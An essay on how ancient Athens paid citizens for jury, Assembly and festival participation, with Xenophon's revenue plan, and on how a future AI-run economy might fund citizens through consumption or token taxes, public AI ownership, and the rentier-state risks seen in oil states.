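Athens introduced public pay when it had an empire, and for a long time no other Greek city is known to have done the same. In Aristophanes' *Wasps*, a young man tries to show his father how little of the city's income reaches jurors, putting the income at nearly 2,000 talents and jury pay at 150. He must have counted all 6,000 men in the jury pool as sitting on 300 days, which never happened. Pritchard puts jury pay at only 53 talents. If the allies were paying for everything, losing them in 404 should have ended the system.

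Judging by the fifth-century figures, the empire's income was probably more important for war than for government. Domestic revenue in 431 was about 400 talents, more than twice what Pritchard thinks government cost in the 420s. The empire also added to that cost, because Athens sent officials abroad to run it and made its allies bring certain cases to Athenian courts. But some domestic revenue depended on the empire, since allied litigants paid court fees and the fleet protected the trade that Athens taxed through harbour dues. Tribute and other imperial income also paid thousands of poorer citizens to serve as rowers and soldiers, usually at twice a juror's daily rate.

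The best evidence that pay for participation did not depend on the empire is that Athens began paying citizens to attend the Assembly in the 390s, after it had lost the empire. The rate started at one obol and soon rose to three. At three obols, paying 6,000 men for 40 meetings cost 20 talents a year, a large new commitment for a city that had recently lost a war. Athens did have some outside help, since Persia paid for its ships and fortifications during part of that decade, and Athenian commanders trying to recover the empire were again taxing shipping in the straits that lead to the Black Sea. A treaty ended that attempt in 386, but Assembly pay continued and later doubled.

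Fawcett argues that democracy survived because taxes replaced tribute. He estimates that by the 320s taxes brought in slightly more than tribute had in the early years of the war with Sparta. His figure for the harbour tax is doubtful, but the general trend is clear. Demosthenes said in 341 that the city's yearly revenue had recently risen from only 130 talents to 400, and a later source gives 1,200 talents under Lycurgus, who controlled the city's finances for twelve years from the mid-330s. In *When I Squeeze You with Eisphorai*, Fawcett (2016) also treats taxes as central to Athenian public finance.

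The period before this recovery shows how vulnerable the system was. In 353 Demosthenes attacked a law that made it easier for state debtors to stay out of prison, warning that it would leave the Assembly, the Council and the courts unpaid. He was exaggerating to win a case, but the threat was plausible. At the pay rates of the 370s, the three bodies would have taken about 45% of a revenue of 130 talents, or about 15% of 400 talents. Even at the higher rates of the 330s, they took only 7% or 8% of 1,200 talents.

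In about 348, after an expensive campaign on the island of Euboea, the courts stopped sitting for a time because military spending had left no money for jurors. The city could ordinarily afford the courts, since a year of jury pay probably cost no more than keeping four or five ships at sea for a season. Athenian democracy could survive without an empire, but its courts could close when the city chose to fight without setting aside money to pay jurors.

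### The fight over the festival fund

Athens also paid citizens to attend its main festivals. The *theorika*, or theoric fund, gave them two obols a day, originally the price of a theatre seat. The fund probably dates from the 350s, when the politician Eubulus and his supporters were trying to restore the city's finances after a failed war against some of its allies. One ancient tradition traces the first grants back further, to Pericles. Unlike misthos, the festival money did not require a man to judge or vote on anything.

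The grants were small. Two obols for each of 30,000 citizens came to less than two talents a day, and Böckh thought they cost 25 to 30 talents a year. Athenians argued mostly about the year-end surplus, which had gone to a military fund but under Eubulus went to the festival fund instead. The citizens elected the festival fund's managers, who also spent the money on docks, roads and a naval arsenal. As the managers gained control of more public spending, the Council was no longer the only body with a full view of the accounts.

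Philip II of Macedon was meanwhile taking cities in the north. In 349 Demosthenes told the Assembly that it had enough money to fight him but was spending it on festivals, and called for the repeal of the laws that protected the fund. The next year Apollodorus, a member of the Council, proposed that the people should decide whether the surplus should go to the festivals or the army. The Assembly voted for the army without opposition. A man named Stephanus then prosecuted him for making an illegal proposal, and a jury annulled the decree and fined Apollodorus a talent. Later commentators say that Eubulus made it a capital crime to propose such a change.

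Demosthenes had good reason to object to this. A rule protecting a benefit for the citizens had prevented them from giving it up, even when everyone who voted wanted to. But the grants would have paid for thirty warships for only about a month, so they can hardly explain why Athens failed to stop Philip. Eubulus' supporters could also credit the avoidance of expensive wars for the tripling of revenue by 341. Demosthenes himself defended the fund that year, arguing that the poor should share in the city's recovery and that attacks on the fund gave the rich an excuse not to do their duty.

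The Athenians finally moved the surplus to the military fund in 339/8, when Philip's army was a few days' march away. Philip defeated them at Chaeronea in 338. The festival grants later resumed. The politician Demades called them the "glue of the democracy", and they seem to have given rich and poor a common reason to avoid conflict and keep the treasury full.

### Xenophon's plan for a public income

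In the mid-350s BC, the soldier and writer Xenophon proposed that the state should provide every citizen with a living. He began his pamphlet, known in English as *On Revenues* or *Ways and Means*, with an excuse he had heard from leading politicians, who admitted that Athens treated its allies unjustly but blamed the poverty of its people. Xenophon wanted to know whether the Athenians could live entirely on the resources of Attica. Sancho Rocher (2024), in *Jenofonte, Póroi*, dates the work to just after Athens' defeat by its rebellious allies and treats the injustice of empire and the search for domestic income as parts of the same problem.

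Some of his proposals were modest. He wanted to attract more resident foreigners by giving them building plots and excusing them from infantry service. He wanted to attract merchants by settling their disputes faster and giving them seats of honour at public events. He also suggested that the state build lodging houses and shops, and perhaps own merchant ships and hire them out.

Xenophon's main proposal was that the state buy slaves and lease them to mine operators, as rich men had long done, until it owned three for every citizen. The general Nicias had leased out a thousand slaves at an obol a day each, and the man who rented them from him had to replace any who died or escaped. At that rate, three slaves would bring in three obols a day, which was the same as a juror's pay and, Xenophon thought, enough to live on.

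The state needed money to start the plan, so Xenophon asked citizens to contribute. A man who gave 1,000 drachmas would receive three obols a day, or 180 drachmas over a 360-day year, a return of 18%. A man who gave 100 drachmas would receive the same three obols, a return of 180%. Xenophon presented these payments as returns on an investment, but they were equal shares of a public income, since they did not depend on how much a person had contributed.

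He would begin with 1,200 slaves and use the profits to buy more. In five or six years, he thought, there would be at least 6,000, producing 60 talents a year. The state could then spend 20 talents on more slaves and 40 on other needs. When it had 10,000 slaves, the income would be 100 talents. This part of the calculation works if a slave cost 180 drachmas and brought in 60 a year. Each year's profits would buy one new slave for every three already owned, and the original 1,200 would pass 6,000 in the sixth year.

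The full plan was far more ambitious and would have required some 63,000 slaves, three for each of about 21,000 citizens. At 180 drachmas each, they would have cost nearly 1,900 talents, more than fourteen times the annual revenue that Demosthenes gives for the worst years. If the state had reinvested all the income, it would have taken about fourteen years to reach that number, and citizens would have received nothing in the meantime. The finished scheme would have produced 630 talents a year, but only if the price of slaves stayed the same while the state bought tens of thousands of them. Xenophon recognised that buying many at once would mean paying more for worse workers, and advised the city to proceed gradually.

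His other main assumption was that the mines could employ any number of people. He argued that more workers always found more silver, that nobody had ever had enough silver to stop wanting more, and that operators constantly complained of a labour shortage. He also thought the silver would never run out. But the mines and the state together had employed perhaps 12,000 slaves before the war with Sparta, and he was proposing to add five times as many to the mines alone. To reduce the risk of digging in new places, he suggested giving each of the ten tribes an equal number of slaves and having the tribes share whatever they found.

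Xenophon does not make entirely clear what citizens would have had to do for their three obols. He promises ample maintenance for every Athenian, which sounds like an unconditional income, but he also expects men to train, guard forts and patrol the countryside more willingly once they receive maintenance for doing so. Either way, citizens would have depended on slaves' forced labour. In a thesis on the pamphlet, Powell rejects some readers' view that the slaves would have lived fairly independently under a kindly state. The text supports her, since Xenophon recommends marking the slaves with a public stamp so that thieves could not sell them abroad.

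The British historian George Grote called Xenophon's scheme a set of "benevolent dreams" and thought Demosthenes' proposals from the same period far more practical. There is no evidence that Athens ever bought slaves for the mines on the scale Xenophon proposed, but several later measures resemble his smaller suggestions. By the 340s courts had to decide commercial disputes within a month, and in 333 the Assembly let merchants from Cyprus acquire land for a temple. The mines were also very busy in the 340s. Nobody can show that Xenophon's pamphlet caused any of this, because Eubulus and other politicians had the same reasons to encourage trade. Athens recovered mainly through peace and commerce, and most citizens who received public money still had to serve the city or at least attend a festival.

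## Paying for participation from machine income

Athens paid its jurors and councillors mainly out of trade, silver and the property of the rich. Modern governments rely far more on taxing wages. In 2023 the average member of the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich democracies, raised 25.5% of its tax revenue from social security contributions and 23.7% from personal income tax (OECD, *Revenue Statistics 2025*). Employees pay most of that income tax. In the 29 countries that could separate it by source, tax on employees' earnings averaged 6.0% of GDP, out of 8.6% for all personal income tax, while tax on individuals' capital income averaged 0.5% (OECD 2025).

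Social contributions and income tax on employees' pay together supply roughly two-fifths of OECD tax revenue. Corporate income tax supplies 11.9%, and to replace them it would have to raise about four and a half times as much as it does now. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) put labour's share of US federal tax revenue at about three quarters.

No tax rate could rescue this revenue in an AI-run economy. In the working paper behind that article, *Public finance in the age of AI* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood show that the most a government can raise from labour shrinks towards zero as capital takes more of national income. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, give the formula for this ceiling as a share of GDP:

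(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks in response to tax. If ε is 0.5, the ceiling is 46% of GDP when capital owners receive 40% of income, just under 10% when they receive 90%, and 1% when they receive 99%. Meanwhile, the state would need more money because people without wages would need some other income. It would have to tax the machines, tax what they produce, or own them.

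### Taxing the machines and what they sell

Korinek and Lockwood would start by taxing consumption. A tax on spending at a constant rate reaches everyone who buys things, including people who live off shares, and does not discourage building data centres. They prove that it has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-off tax on existing wealth. A 25% sales tax is equivalent to taking 20% of both, since $100 then buys goods worth $80 before tax. When wages disappear, the part that falls on wealth remains.

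Taxing spending has a weakness if most people live on public money. When the state pays a citizen $100 and collects $20 of it back in tax on purchases, it has only cut its payment to $80. New revenue would have to come from the spending of people with private incomes, mainly the owners of AI companies and other capital. If they reinvested nearly everything they earned, there would be little spending to tax.

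A token tax is a more specialised tax on consumption. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models read and produce, and AI companies often charge by the token. Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge set as a percentage of the customer's bill. The government of the customer's country would receive the money, even if the data centre were abroad. Businesses that use AI to make something else would not pay, which avoids taxing the same product several times. In an AI-run economy, however, most AI work would probably be done for such businesses, and the tax would not apply to it until the finished product reached a household.

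The tax would also be hard to enforce. Companies could under-report tokens, hide the ones a model uses while reasoning, or secretly substitute a cheaper model. Irwin and colleagues want cloud computing providers to check the counts. If that failed, the state would charge a standard amount for each type of model or, as a last resort, inspect the company's systems from the inside. They acknowledge that the first two methods remain unsolved problems, and that a company running an open model on its own hardware could escape the system. They also argue that as models became more efficient, a token tax would lose less revenue than a tax on computation, because a more efficient model might do half the computation for the same number of tokens. But their tax is a percentage of the price, so its revenue would also fall if greater efficiency made tokens cheaper.

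Taxing capital directly would reach profits that nobody spends. Korinek and Lockwood distinguish the normal return, which investors need before they will invest at all, from rents, which are anything above it. If a company would build a data centre for an 8% return and earns 20%, the state could in principle take most of the other 12 points and the company would still build. In practice officials cannot easily tell a rent from the reward for a gamble that paid off. Taxes on robots or computer hardware fall on the normal return as well, so the two economists advise against them while humans still own and direct the investment. (Korinek has an unpaid position on an advisory council at Anthropic, an AI company, which had no part in the analysis.)

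Taxing capital income could cause large losses. Dorrell cites a model of the UK by researchers at the International Monetary Fund, in which a 15% tax on capital income reduced households' total income by more than twice the revenue it raised. That model describes an economy where people still work. Owners can also move their capital, or at least their profits, abroad. An Athenian landowner could hide his money but not move his farm out of the Assembly's reach, whereas an AI company can register its software in a country with lower taxes. Small countries also face pressure from the US, which has threatened tariffs against governments that tax American digital companies.

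Korinek and Lockwood also consider a more distant possibility, in which AI systems run companies themselves and reinvest nearly all the proceeds. Such companies might report little profit and sell little to humans, so taxes on profits and sales would raise little money. Korinek and Lockwood therefore treat AI capital like a forest that people can harvest each year. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax on it equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at about 4%. The state would take $4 a year from every $100 of AI capital, and the rest could keep growing. The model assumes that the government can enforce the tax.

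### Owning the companies

A government that owned shares in AI companies could collect dividends like any other shareholder, without having to work out which profits were rents. Its income would rise if the companies did well. In April 2026 OpenAI suggested a national fund that would invest in AI and other companies and pay the returns to American citizens. AI companies would provide some of the initial money, according to The Next Web (2026).

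In June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create a much larger public fund. Fortune (2026) reports that it would impose a one-time tax requiring AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales to hand over half their stock. Sanders values the fund at $7 trillion and expects a 5% dividend, which would be $350 billion a year, or about $1,000 for each American. More than two-thirds of respondents to one survey supported making AI companies give half their stock to a public fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*).

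The 5% is optimistic. American shares as a whole have recently paid dividends of little more than 1% of their price, and fast-growing technology companies often pay none. At 1%, the fund would produce only about $200 a person. It could raise more by selling shares, but then it would have less to invest. It could also use its votes to demand higher dividends, but then the companies would have less to invest. The fund's value would collapse if AI share prices did.

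Under the Sanders bill, seven commissioners nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate would control the publicly owned fund. They would answer to the public only through politicians who had an interest in the money. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* points out how much power the commissioners would have over the AI industry. A government that depends on AI dividends also has a reason not to regulate the companies that pay them. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may see such a fund partly as insurance against regulation.

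Shares could instead go directly to individuals. The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?* argues that displaced workers should own the capital that replaced them, rather than receive retraining or a cheque. Private ownership would give people an income that no minister had to approve each year. But they could sell their shares when short of money, and after a generation ownership might be concentrated again, as land ownership was in Sparta.

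### The rentier-state argument

Even if one of these methods raised enough money, it might make government less accountable. Political scientists developed this argument to explain countries that live on oil. They call a country a rentier state if its government lives mainly on income of this kind instead of taxing its people's work. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. The government earns money from a resource that only a few people are needed to extract.
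2. It therefore has little need to tax the rest of the population, so it never has to bargain with them for revenue.
3. It also gains little by educating them or helping their businesses, since their prosperity adds almost nothing to the budget.
4. It can use the money to buy support with jobs and benefits, or to pay police and soldiers who suppress opposition.
5. Citizens who pay no tax feel less entitled to ask where the money went, and have less reason to find out.

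Drago and Laine (2025) apply this to AI in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that once AI can do everyone's job, ordinary people will have only their votes and the threat of revolt to make states and companies look after them. AI, like oil, takes a lot of capital to develop, and a few companies and countries would control it. A government could live on taxes from those companies and would have no financial reason to pay for schools, hospitals or a basic income.

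They expect the effect to be stronger than with oil. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army, and its oil will eventually run out, so a far-sighted ruler has some reason to develop other industries. AI could replace the officials and soldiers too, and it would keep improving. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, also describes AI concentrating the economy and breaking democratic institutions, but he presents this as an unlikely extreme.

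The comparison with oil is imperfect because governments of oil states usually own the oil in the ground, while private companies own most advanced AI. A government that taxed those companies would still depend on taxpayers, but it would have to bargain with the companies instead of the voters. Dorrell warns that governments might come to answer to a narrower group of corporate interests.

Drago and Laine mix two claims that should be kept separate: that rulers will let people become poor, and that people will lose control of their rulers. Their best evidence is a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries received slightly over $8,000 a person per year from natural resources, and each had had the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971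 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor while the president's circle took the money.

Eibl and Hertog think Oman's rulers spent money on the population because they feared revolt. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler who gives in to threats can later change his mind, and that AI surveillance and weapons could make the threats empty. Irwin and colleagues are wrong that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. But good hospitals did not give Omanis a way to remove the sultan. An AI-run state might treat its citizens much as Oman has, keeping them healthy and comfortable while giving them little control over the government.

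### Does oil make countries less democratic?

The political scientist Michael Ross produced the best-known evidence for the rentier argument. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), he compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for differences in income and other factors. The pattern also held outside the Middle East. He found some support for several explanations, including low taxes, high spending on patronage and larger security forces.

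Comparisons between countries can mislead, though. Countries with weak governments and little industry may have been likely to become dictatorships anyway, and may have depended on oil because they sold nothing else. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Using data going back to 1800, they tested whether each country became less democratic than it would otherwise have been after it began to rely on oil or minerals. They found no general tendency towards dictatorship, and in some of their tests resource income was associated with more democracy.

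Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil until the 1970s, when governments in many producing countries took over the industry. Before the takeovers, those governments received too little of the oil money to be rentier states. When Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and let the effect change over time, oil appeared to hinder democracy after the takeovers but not before. This explanation is plausible, but it means the evidence for the curse comes from a few decades and a limited number of countries.

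How democratic a country is before the money arrives seems to matter a great deal. *The Intelligence Curse*, by Drago and Laine, cites a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not. It contrasts Norway, which avoided the harm, with the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which did not. One reader commented that the two countries differ in too many other ways to prove anything about institutions. That objection is fair, but it applies less to Masi and Ricciuti's larger comparison.

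None of these studies includes a country whose people had stopped working. Even where oil paid for nearly everything the government did, people still had to staff its offices and fight its wars. The record of oil states therefore supports a weaker claim than Drago and Laine's. Income from outside the working population probably helps autocrats stay in power, and established democracies can survive a large amount of it.

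### Do people watch tax money more closely?

Experiments can directly test one link in the argument, whether people care less about public money that did not come from their taxes. In *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013), Laura Paler reports an experiment with 1,863 people in Blora, a district of Central Java in Indonesia. She randomly varied whether they thought of the district's budget as a windfall or as tax money. She also varied how much they learned about how the district used it.

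People who had thought about taxes were more willing to monitor the budget and to take political action against the district's leaders. This supports the rentier argument. But information about spending narrowed the difference by making people in the windfall group more willing to act. Some of them may have been passive because they knew little about the money, not because they were indifferent to it.

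Brandon de la Cuesta, Lucy Martin, Helen Milner and Daniel Nielson found a different result in Ghana and Uganda. *Foreign Aid, Oil Revenues, and Political Accountability* (2021) reports six experiments comparing people's reactions to public money from taxes, oil and foreign aid. People demanded accountability to a similar degree whatever the source. In *Owning It* (2022), the same researchers argue that demands for accountability depend on whether people feel the money belongs to them. Ghanaians can feel this about oil under their own seabed without having paid a tax on it.

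One explanation could reconcile the two sets of results. Paler's tax group may have felt a stronger claim to the money because she had reminded them of paying, while many people in Ghana and Uganda already felt that they owned the oil. If so, a fund that gives every citizen a visible share in AI companies would be better for oversight than an equally large tax that companies pay without citizens noticing. The effect might wear off, since the experiments measured what people did soon after researchers had drawn their attention to a particular budget. The experiments also took place in economies where most adults work.

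The experiments also examine only how citizens respond, not how governments do. Even if people in Ghana were just as angry about stolen oil money as about stolen taxes, a government that did not need their taxes could still ignore them.

### Norway, Alaska and Kuwait

The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) reports that Sanders cites Norway and Alaska as models. Kuwait created a national fund before either did. All three save oil income for their people, but they differ in who controls the money and whether democracy came first.

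| | Norway | Alaska | Kuwait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the fund | Parliament sets the rules, and the central bank invests under the finance ministry | Trustees chosen by the governor invest, and the legislature decides what to spend | A board under the finance minister, with accounts closed to the public |
| Democracy before oil income | Yes | Yes, as a US state | No |
| How citizens benefit | Public services | Cash dividend and public services | Public jobs, services and subsidies |

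Norway had been a stable democracy for more than sixty years when companies found oil in its waters in 1969. Its oil fund is now worth more than $2 trillion, or over $350,000 for each Norwegian. Under a rule that parliament has endorsed, the government should spend only about the fund's expected return, currently 3% a year, so most of the capital stays invested. The fund publishes all its shareholdings. Citizens receive no personal dividend but benefit through the national budget, which their representatives debate line by line.

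But Norwegians also work and pay high taxes. Drago and Laine put oil at about 30% of state revenue, so the government still needs the working population for most of the rest. Norway shows that a democracy can manage a large unearned income without losing control of it, but not what would happen if that income made up 90% of revenue.

Alaska's voters created their Permanent Fund by constitutional amendment in 1976, eight years after the state's largest oilfield was discovered. Nobody can spend the fund's capital without another amendment, which needs a popular vote. The state abolished its income tax in 1980 and has paid nearly every resident an annual dividend since 1982. People guard the dividend closely. When the state asked them in 1999 whether it could use some of the fund's earnings to pay for government, about 83% said no.

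This did not make the dividend secure. In 2016, after oil revenue collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for that year's payment, which fell to $1,022. A state senator sued, and in 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the legislature and governor could set the dividend like any other spending. It has competed with schools and other services for money every year since. Voters had protected the capital in the constitution but left the payment to politicians. A state that paid its citizens to audit the government would have to protect the payment too, or officials under investigation could vote to stop paying the auditors. Athens had a milder form of this problem when a war used up the money for jurors' pay and the courts closed.

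Alaska is also an easy test because it has about 740,000 people and belongs to a federation that taxes wages, runs its own courts and would not let a governor cancel elections.

Kuwait's ruling family controlled the oil money before the country had an elected parliament. Kuwait began investing abroad in 1953, became independent in 1961 and elected its first National Assembly in 1963. Its sovereign wealth fund, now thought to be worth around $1 trillion, reports to the cabinet, and the law forbids its staff to disclose its affairs to the public. Citizens pay no income tax, and most who work have government jobs.

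Kuwaitis paid no tax, but their Assembly could question ministers and force them out. After the fund lost large sums on investments in Spain, citizens wanted to know where the money had gone, and in 1993 the Assembly passed a law that tightened the auditing of public money. This contradicts the simplest version of the rentier argument, which predicts that Kuwait would have no significant parliament. However, citizens could not protect the Assembly from the emir, who suspended it from 1976 to 1981 and again from 1986 to 1992.

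In May 2024 Kuwait's emir, Sheikh Mishal, dissolved the National Assembly a few weeks after an election and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. In the meantime, he and his cabinet make the laws. The government has since taken citizenship away from tens of thousands of people, who can also lose state benefits as a result. The suspension did not interrupt the state's oil income, which does not depend on a sitting parliament. A ruler who closed parliament in a country that depended on income tax would have to worry that people might stop paying.

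In these three places, citizens had more control over the money where elected government came first. Norwegians and Alaskans already had elected governments that could write the rules for the money, while Kuwaitis had to ask for influence over a fund that somebody else controlled. Venezuela complicates the pattern, because it depended on oil long before it became a democracy in 1958, and the democracy then lasted about forty years. Still, it would be sensible to settle who controls AI income while governments still need workers, because once a fund exists, the people who run it will have the means to resist changes.

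### What the Athenian amount of service would cost today

In the 330s and 320s BCE, Athens paid for an average of roughly 20 to 27 days of service a year per adult citizen. In a large democracy such as the United States, where the Census Bureau counted about 267 million adults in 2024, the same average per adult would require between 5.3 billion and 7.2 billion days of service a year.

The cost then depends on the daily rate. Federal courts pay jurors $50 a day. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts median full-time earnings in 2024 at about $1,160 a week, or $232 a day. Athens paid an average of about four and a half obols across its juries, Council and Assembly. That was around half an unskilled labourer's wage, which building accounts from the period record as nine obols. The nearest modern equivalent is therefore half a median day's pay, or $116. The last column uses the official figure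 for US GDP in 2024, about $29.3 trillion.

| Daily rate | Yearly cost | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| $50 (federal juror's fee) | $267 billion to $360 billion | 0.9% to 1.2% |
| $116 (half a median day's pay) | $619 billion to $836 billion | 2.1% to 2.9% |
| $232 (a full median day's pay) | $1.24 trillion to $1.67 trillion | 4.2% to 5.7% |

At half pay, the bill would approach US defence spending, which is about 3% of GDP. The table leaves out the cost of meeting rooms, staff and travel, which would be large for 267 million people.

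For now, the lost work would be a bigger problem than the payments. Someone with a full-time job works about 250 days a year, so 20 to 27 days of service would take up 8% to 11% of them. In an AI-run economy, no work would be lost, and the payments would only move income from machines to people who needed an income anyway. The $350 billion that Sanders expects from his fund would pay for about 26 days of service from every adult at the juror's rate. An adult who served those days would receive about $1,300, compared with $1,000 without serving under his plan. At a 1% dividend, the fund would pay for only five days.

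A country could spend much less by choosing fewer people and giving them more to do. *The Intelligence Curse* calls for more democratic institutions, and *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* replies that these should include permanent citizens' assemblies chosen by lot. If one adult in a hundred served for 200 days at the full median wage, this would cost about $124 billion, or 0.4% of GDP. But 99% of adults would take no part in any given year.

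## Why thousands of Athenians turned up to serve

Athens could pay its jurors, but it did not compel them to come. Each year's pool of 6,000 volunteers included about one in three of the men old enough to serve, and its members decided each morning whether to go to court. As far as historians can tell, the courts always found enough jurors. There may have been competition for places in the pool, since many surviving jurors' name plates carry traces of an earlier name, which suggests that new men regularly replaced earlier members.

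### One vote among hundreds

In *Civic Engagement and the Athenian Jury*, Lanni (2026) asks why Athenians served on juries when one vote among 201 or 501 would almost never decide a case. Surviving speeches mention two trials that were decided by a single vote. In one, the jury convicted Euaion, who had killed someone at a dinner party. In the other, Lycurgus narrowly failed to convict Leocrates, who had left Athens after the defeat at Chaeronea. These reports may be unreliable, because speakers had reasons to misstate the count.

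Political scientists have the same problem with elections and call it the paradox of voter turnout. Anthony Downs set it out in 1957, and William Riker and Peter Ordeshook put it into a formula in 1968:

R = pB − C + D

R is what a person gains overall by voting. p is the chance that their vote decides the result, and B is how much they would benefit if their preferred side won. C is what they give up to vote, such as time. D is everything else they get from voting, whatever the result. In a national election p is so small that pB is practically zero, and even the effort of a short walk to the polling station outweighs it. D must therefore account for most of the turnout, unless voters badly overestimate p. The formula's weakness is that D can explain any behaviour until someone says what it consists of and finds evidence for it.

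An Athenian juror was much more likely than a modern voter to cast the deciding vote. His vote was decisive if the other 200 or 500 jurors split evenly. The table gives the chance of this for a given expected split, assuming that jurors decided independently.

| Likely split of the jury | Jury of 201 | Jury of 501 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 50% | 1 in 18 | 1 in 28 |
| 55% to 45% | 1 in 48 | 1 in 350 |
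| 60% to 40% | 1 in 1,050 | 1 in 760,000 |
| Unknown, with every split equally likely | 1 in 201 | 1 in 501 |

On the last assumption, a man who sat in 50 public trials a year could expect to cast a deciding vote about once in ten years. Even at those odds of 1 in 501, a labourer who gave up nine obols in wages to earn three as a juror would find the six lost obols worth it only if he valued the right verdict at about 500 drachmas, or 334 days' wages. He might have cared that much about a traitor going free, but hardly about a stranger's contract, and when he set out in the morning he usually did not know which case he would hear.

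### What the pay was worth

Jury pay was two obols a day in the mid-fifth century. It rose to three in about 425 BCE and was still three a century later, although daily wages had risen from about six obols to between nine and fifteen. Assembly pay increased more, from one obol for a principal meeting in the 390s to nine in the 320s, for about half a day's attendance.

| Service | Pay (obols) | Wages lost (obols) | Share of lost wages covered |
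|---|---|---|---|
| Full day on a jury, late fifth century | 3 | 6 | 50% |
| Full day on a jury, later fourth century | 3 | 9 to 15 | 20% to 33% |
| Ordinary Assembly meeting, 320s | 6 | 4.5 to 7.5 | 80% to 133% |
| Principal Assembly meeting, 320s | 9 | 4.5 to 7.5 | 120% to 200% |

The allotment turned some men away unpaid, so the average reward for coming was even lower. If 2,000 men came for 1,500 places, the three obols averaged out to two and a quarter per man. Lanni accepts that pay was part of the reason thousands of men kept coming, but concludes that pay this low cannot fully explain it.

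Robert Sing looks at the same figures in *The Rates of Jury Pay and Assembly Pay in Fourth-Century Athens* and concludes that most jurors were men who worked for a living but were not destitute, and that those with young adult children volunteered most often. A farmer of fifty whose son could do the ploughing lost little by spending a day in town. As the value of jury pay fell, men who lost more by serving probably came less often. On this account, juries became less diverse, but Athens never ran short of jurors and so had no need to raise their pay. Lanni describes Sing as treating pay as the main incentive.

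Sing's explanation depends on how much spare time a farmer had. Stephen Todd, who thought farmers dominated the juries, estimated that a farm needed no more than 200 days of a man's work a year. Sing prefers a detailed model by Thomas Gallant, which implies about 245 to 280 days. By Gallant's figures, a farmer with only his wife to help him could not have gone to court very often, but a grown son's help would have let him go much more often.

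However, many members of the pool must have been under 45, even if older men took most of the seats on an ordinary day. On the age estimates that Sing uses, only about 7,700 citizens were 45 or over, and nearly four in five of them would have had to volunteer to fill the pool on their own. Jurors were also registered in districts all over Attica. About 23% of those whose plates survive belonged to city districts, 42% to coastal districts and 35% to inland ones, close to the distribution of seats on the Council. But a man kept his family's district when he moved, so some of the "inland" jurors probably lived in Athens.

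A man with no job lost no wages by serving, and three obols could still buy his food. In 329/8 the city allowed its public slaves three obols a day for their upkeep, and it gave disabled citizens who qualified for support only two.

The frozen rate shows that three obols were enough to attract jurors, but not that they would have come for nothing. Athens seems never to have tried this, and its courts closed when the money for pay ran out. Lanni and Sing may partly be answering different questions. Sing explains well who could afford to go to court, but a man with a free day and a grown son could also have stayed at home or found better-paid work.

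### Reputation and duty

Social pressure can get people to vote. Before a 2006 primary election in Michigan, Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer sent different letters to tens of thousands of households. A letter about civic duty raised turnout by about two percentage points, while a letter that listed which neighbours had voted and promised an updated list after the election raised it by eight.

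Jurors had less to gain in this way. The city awarded crowns to councillors and other officials but not to jurors. Litigants seeking the jury's favour listed warships they had paid for and campaigns they had fought in, but never jury service. No surviving gravestone carving commemorates it either. This evidence comes mostly from richer families, who could afford speechwriters and carved monuments and had less need of a juror's three obols, so it may understate how much ordinary men valued jury service. Some Athenians were buried with their juror's plates, which suggests that they or their relatives were proud of the work.

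Serving as a juror could also damage a man's reputation. Bystanders watched the trials, and speakers warned jurors that other citizens, and even the women of their own families, would ask how they had voted. Lanni has argued that this publicity partly made up for the fact that jurors, unlike officials, faced no audit. The secret ballot must have weakened its effect, since a juror could lie about his vote. Some risk remained, though, so a man who cared only about his reputation had reason to stay at home.

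Duty is the usual explanation for modern turnout, but Lanni doubts that it applied to Athenian juries. There is no sign that anyone expected members of the jury pool to serve a minimum number of days, or at all. In Thucydides' version of the funeral speech, Pericles criticises citizens who take no interest in public affairs, but he seems to mean debate in the Assembly. Writers also describe jurors as mostly old and poor. If Athenians had considered jury service a duty, they would presumably have expected it of the young and the rich too. This is good evidence against a general duty, but some volunteers may still have felt one, and Athens needed only a third of those eligible.

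### The satisfaction of judging

That leaves what political scientists call expressive benefits, the satisfaction of expressing a view whether or not it changes the result. Lanni thinks these benefits were probably the jurors' most important motive, and that Athenian courts provided them in two forms.

First, a poor man could pass judgment on a rich one. Philocleon, the old juror in Aristophanes' *Wasps*, boasts that tall, important men wait for him at the court railings and beg for his help, and that one of them offers a hand "fresh from stealing public money". He compares his power to that of Zeus. Jurors could also make their opinions known before the vote. They shouted at speakers they disliked so often that the Greeks had a word for it, *thorubos*.

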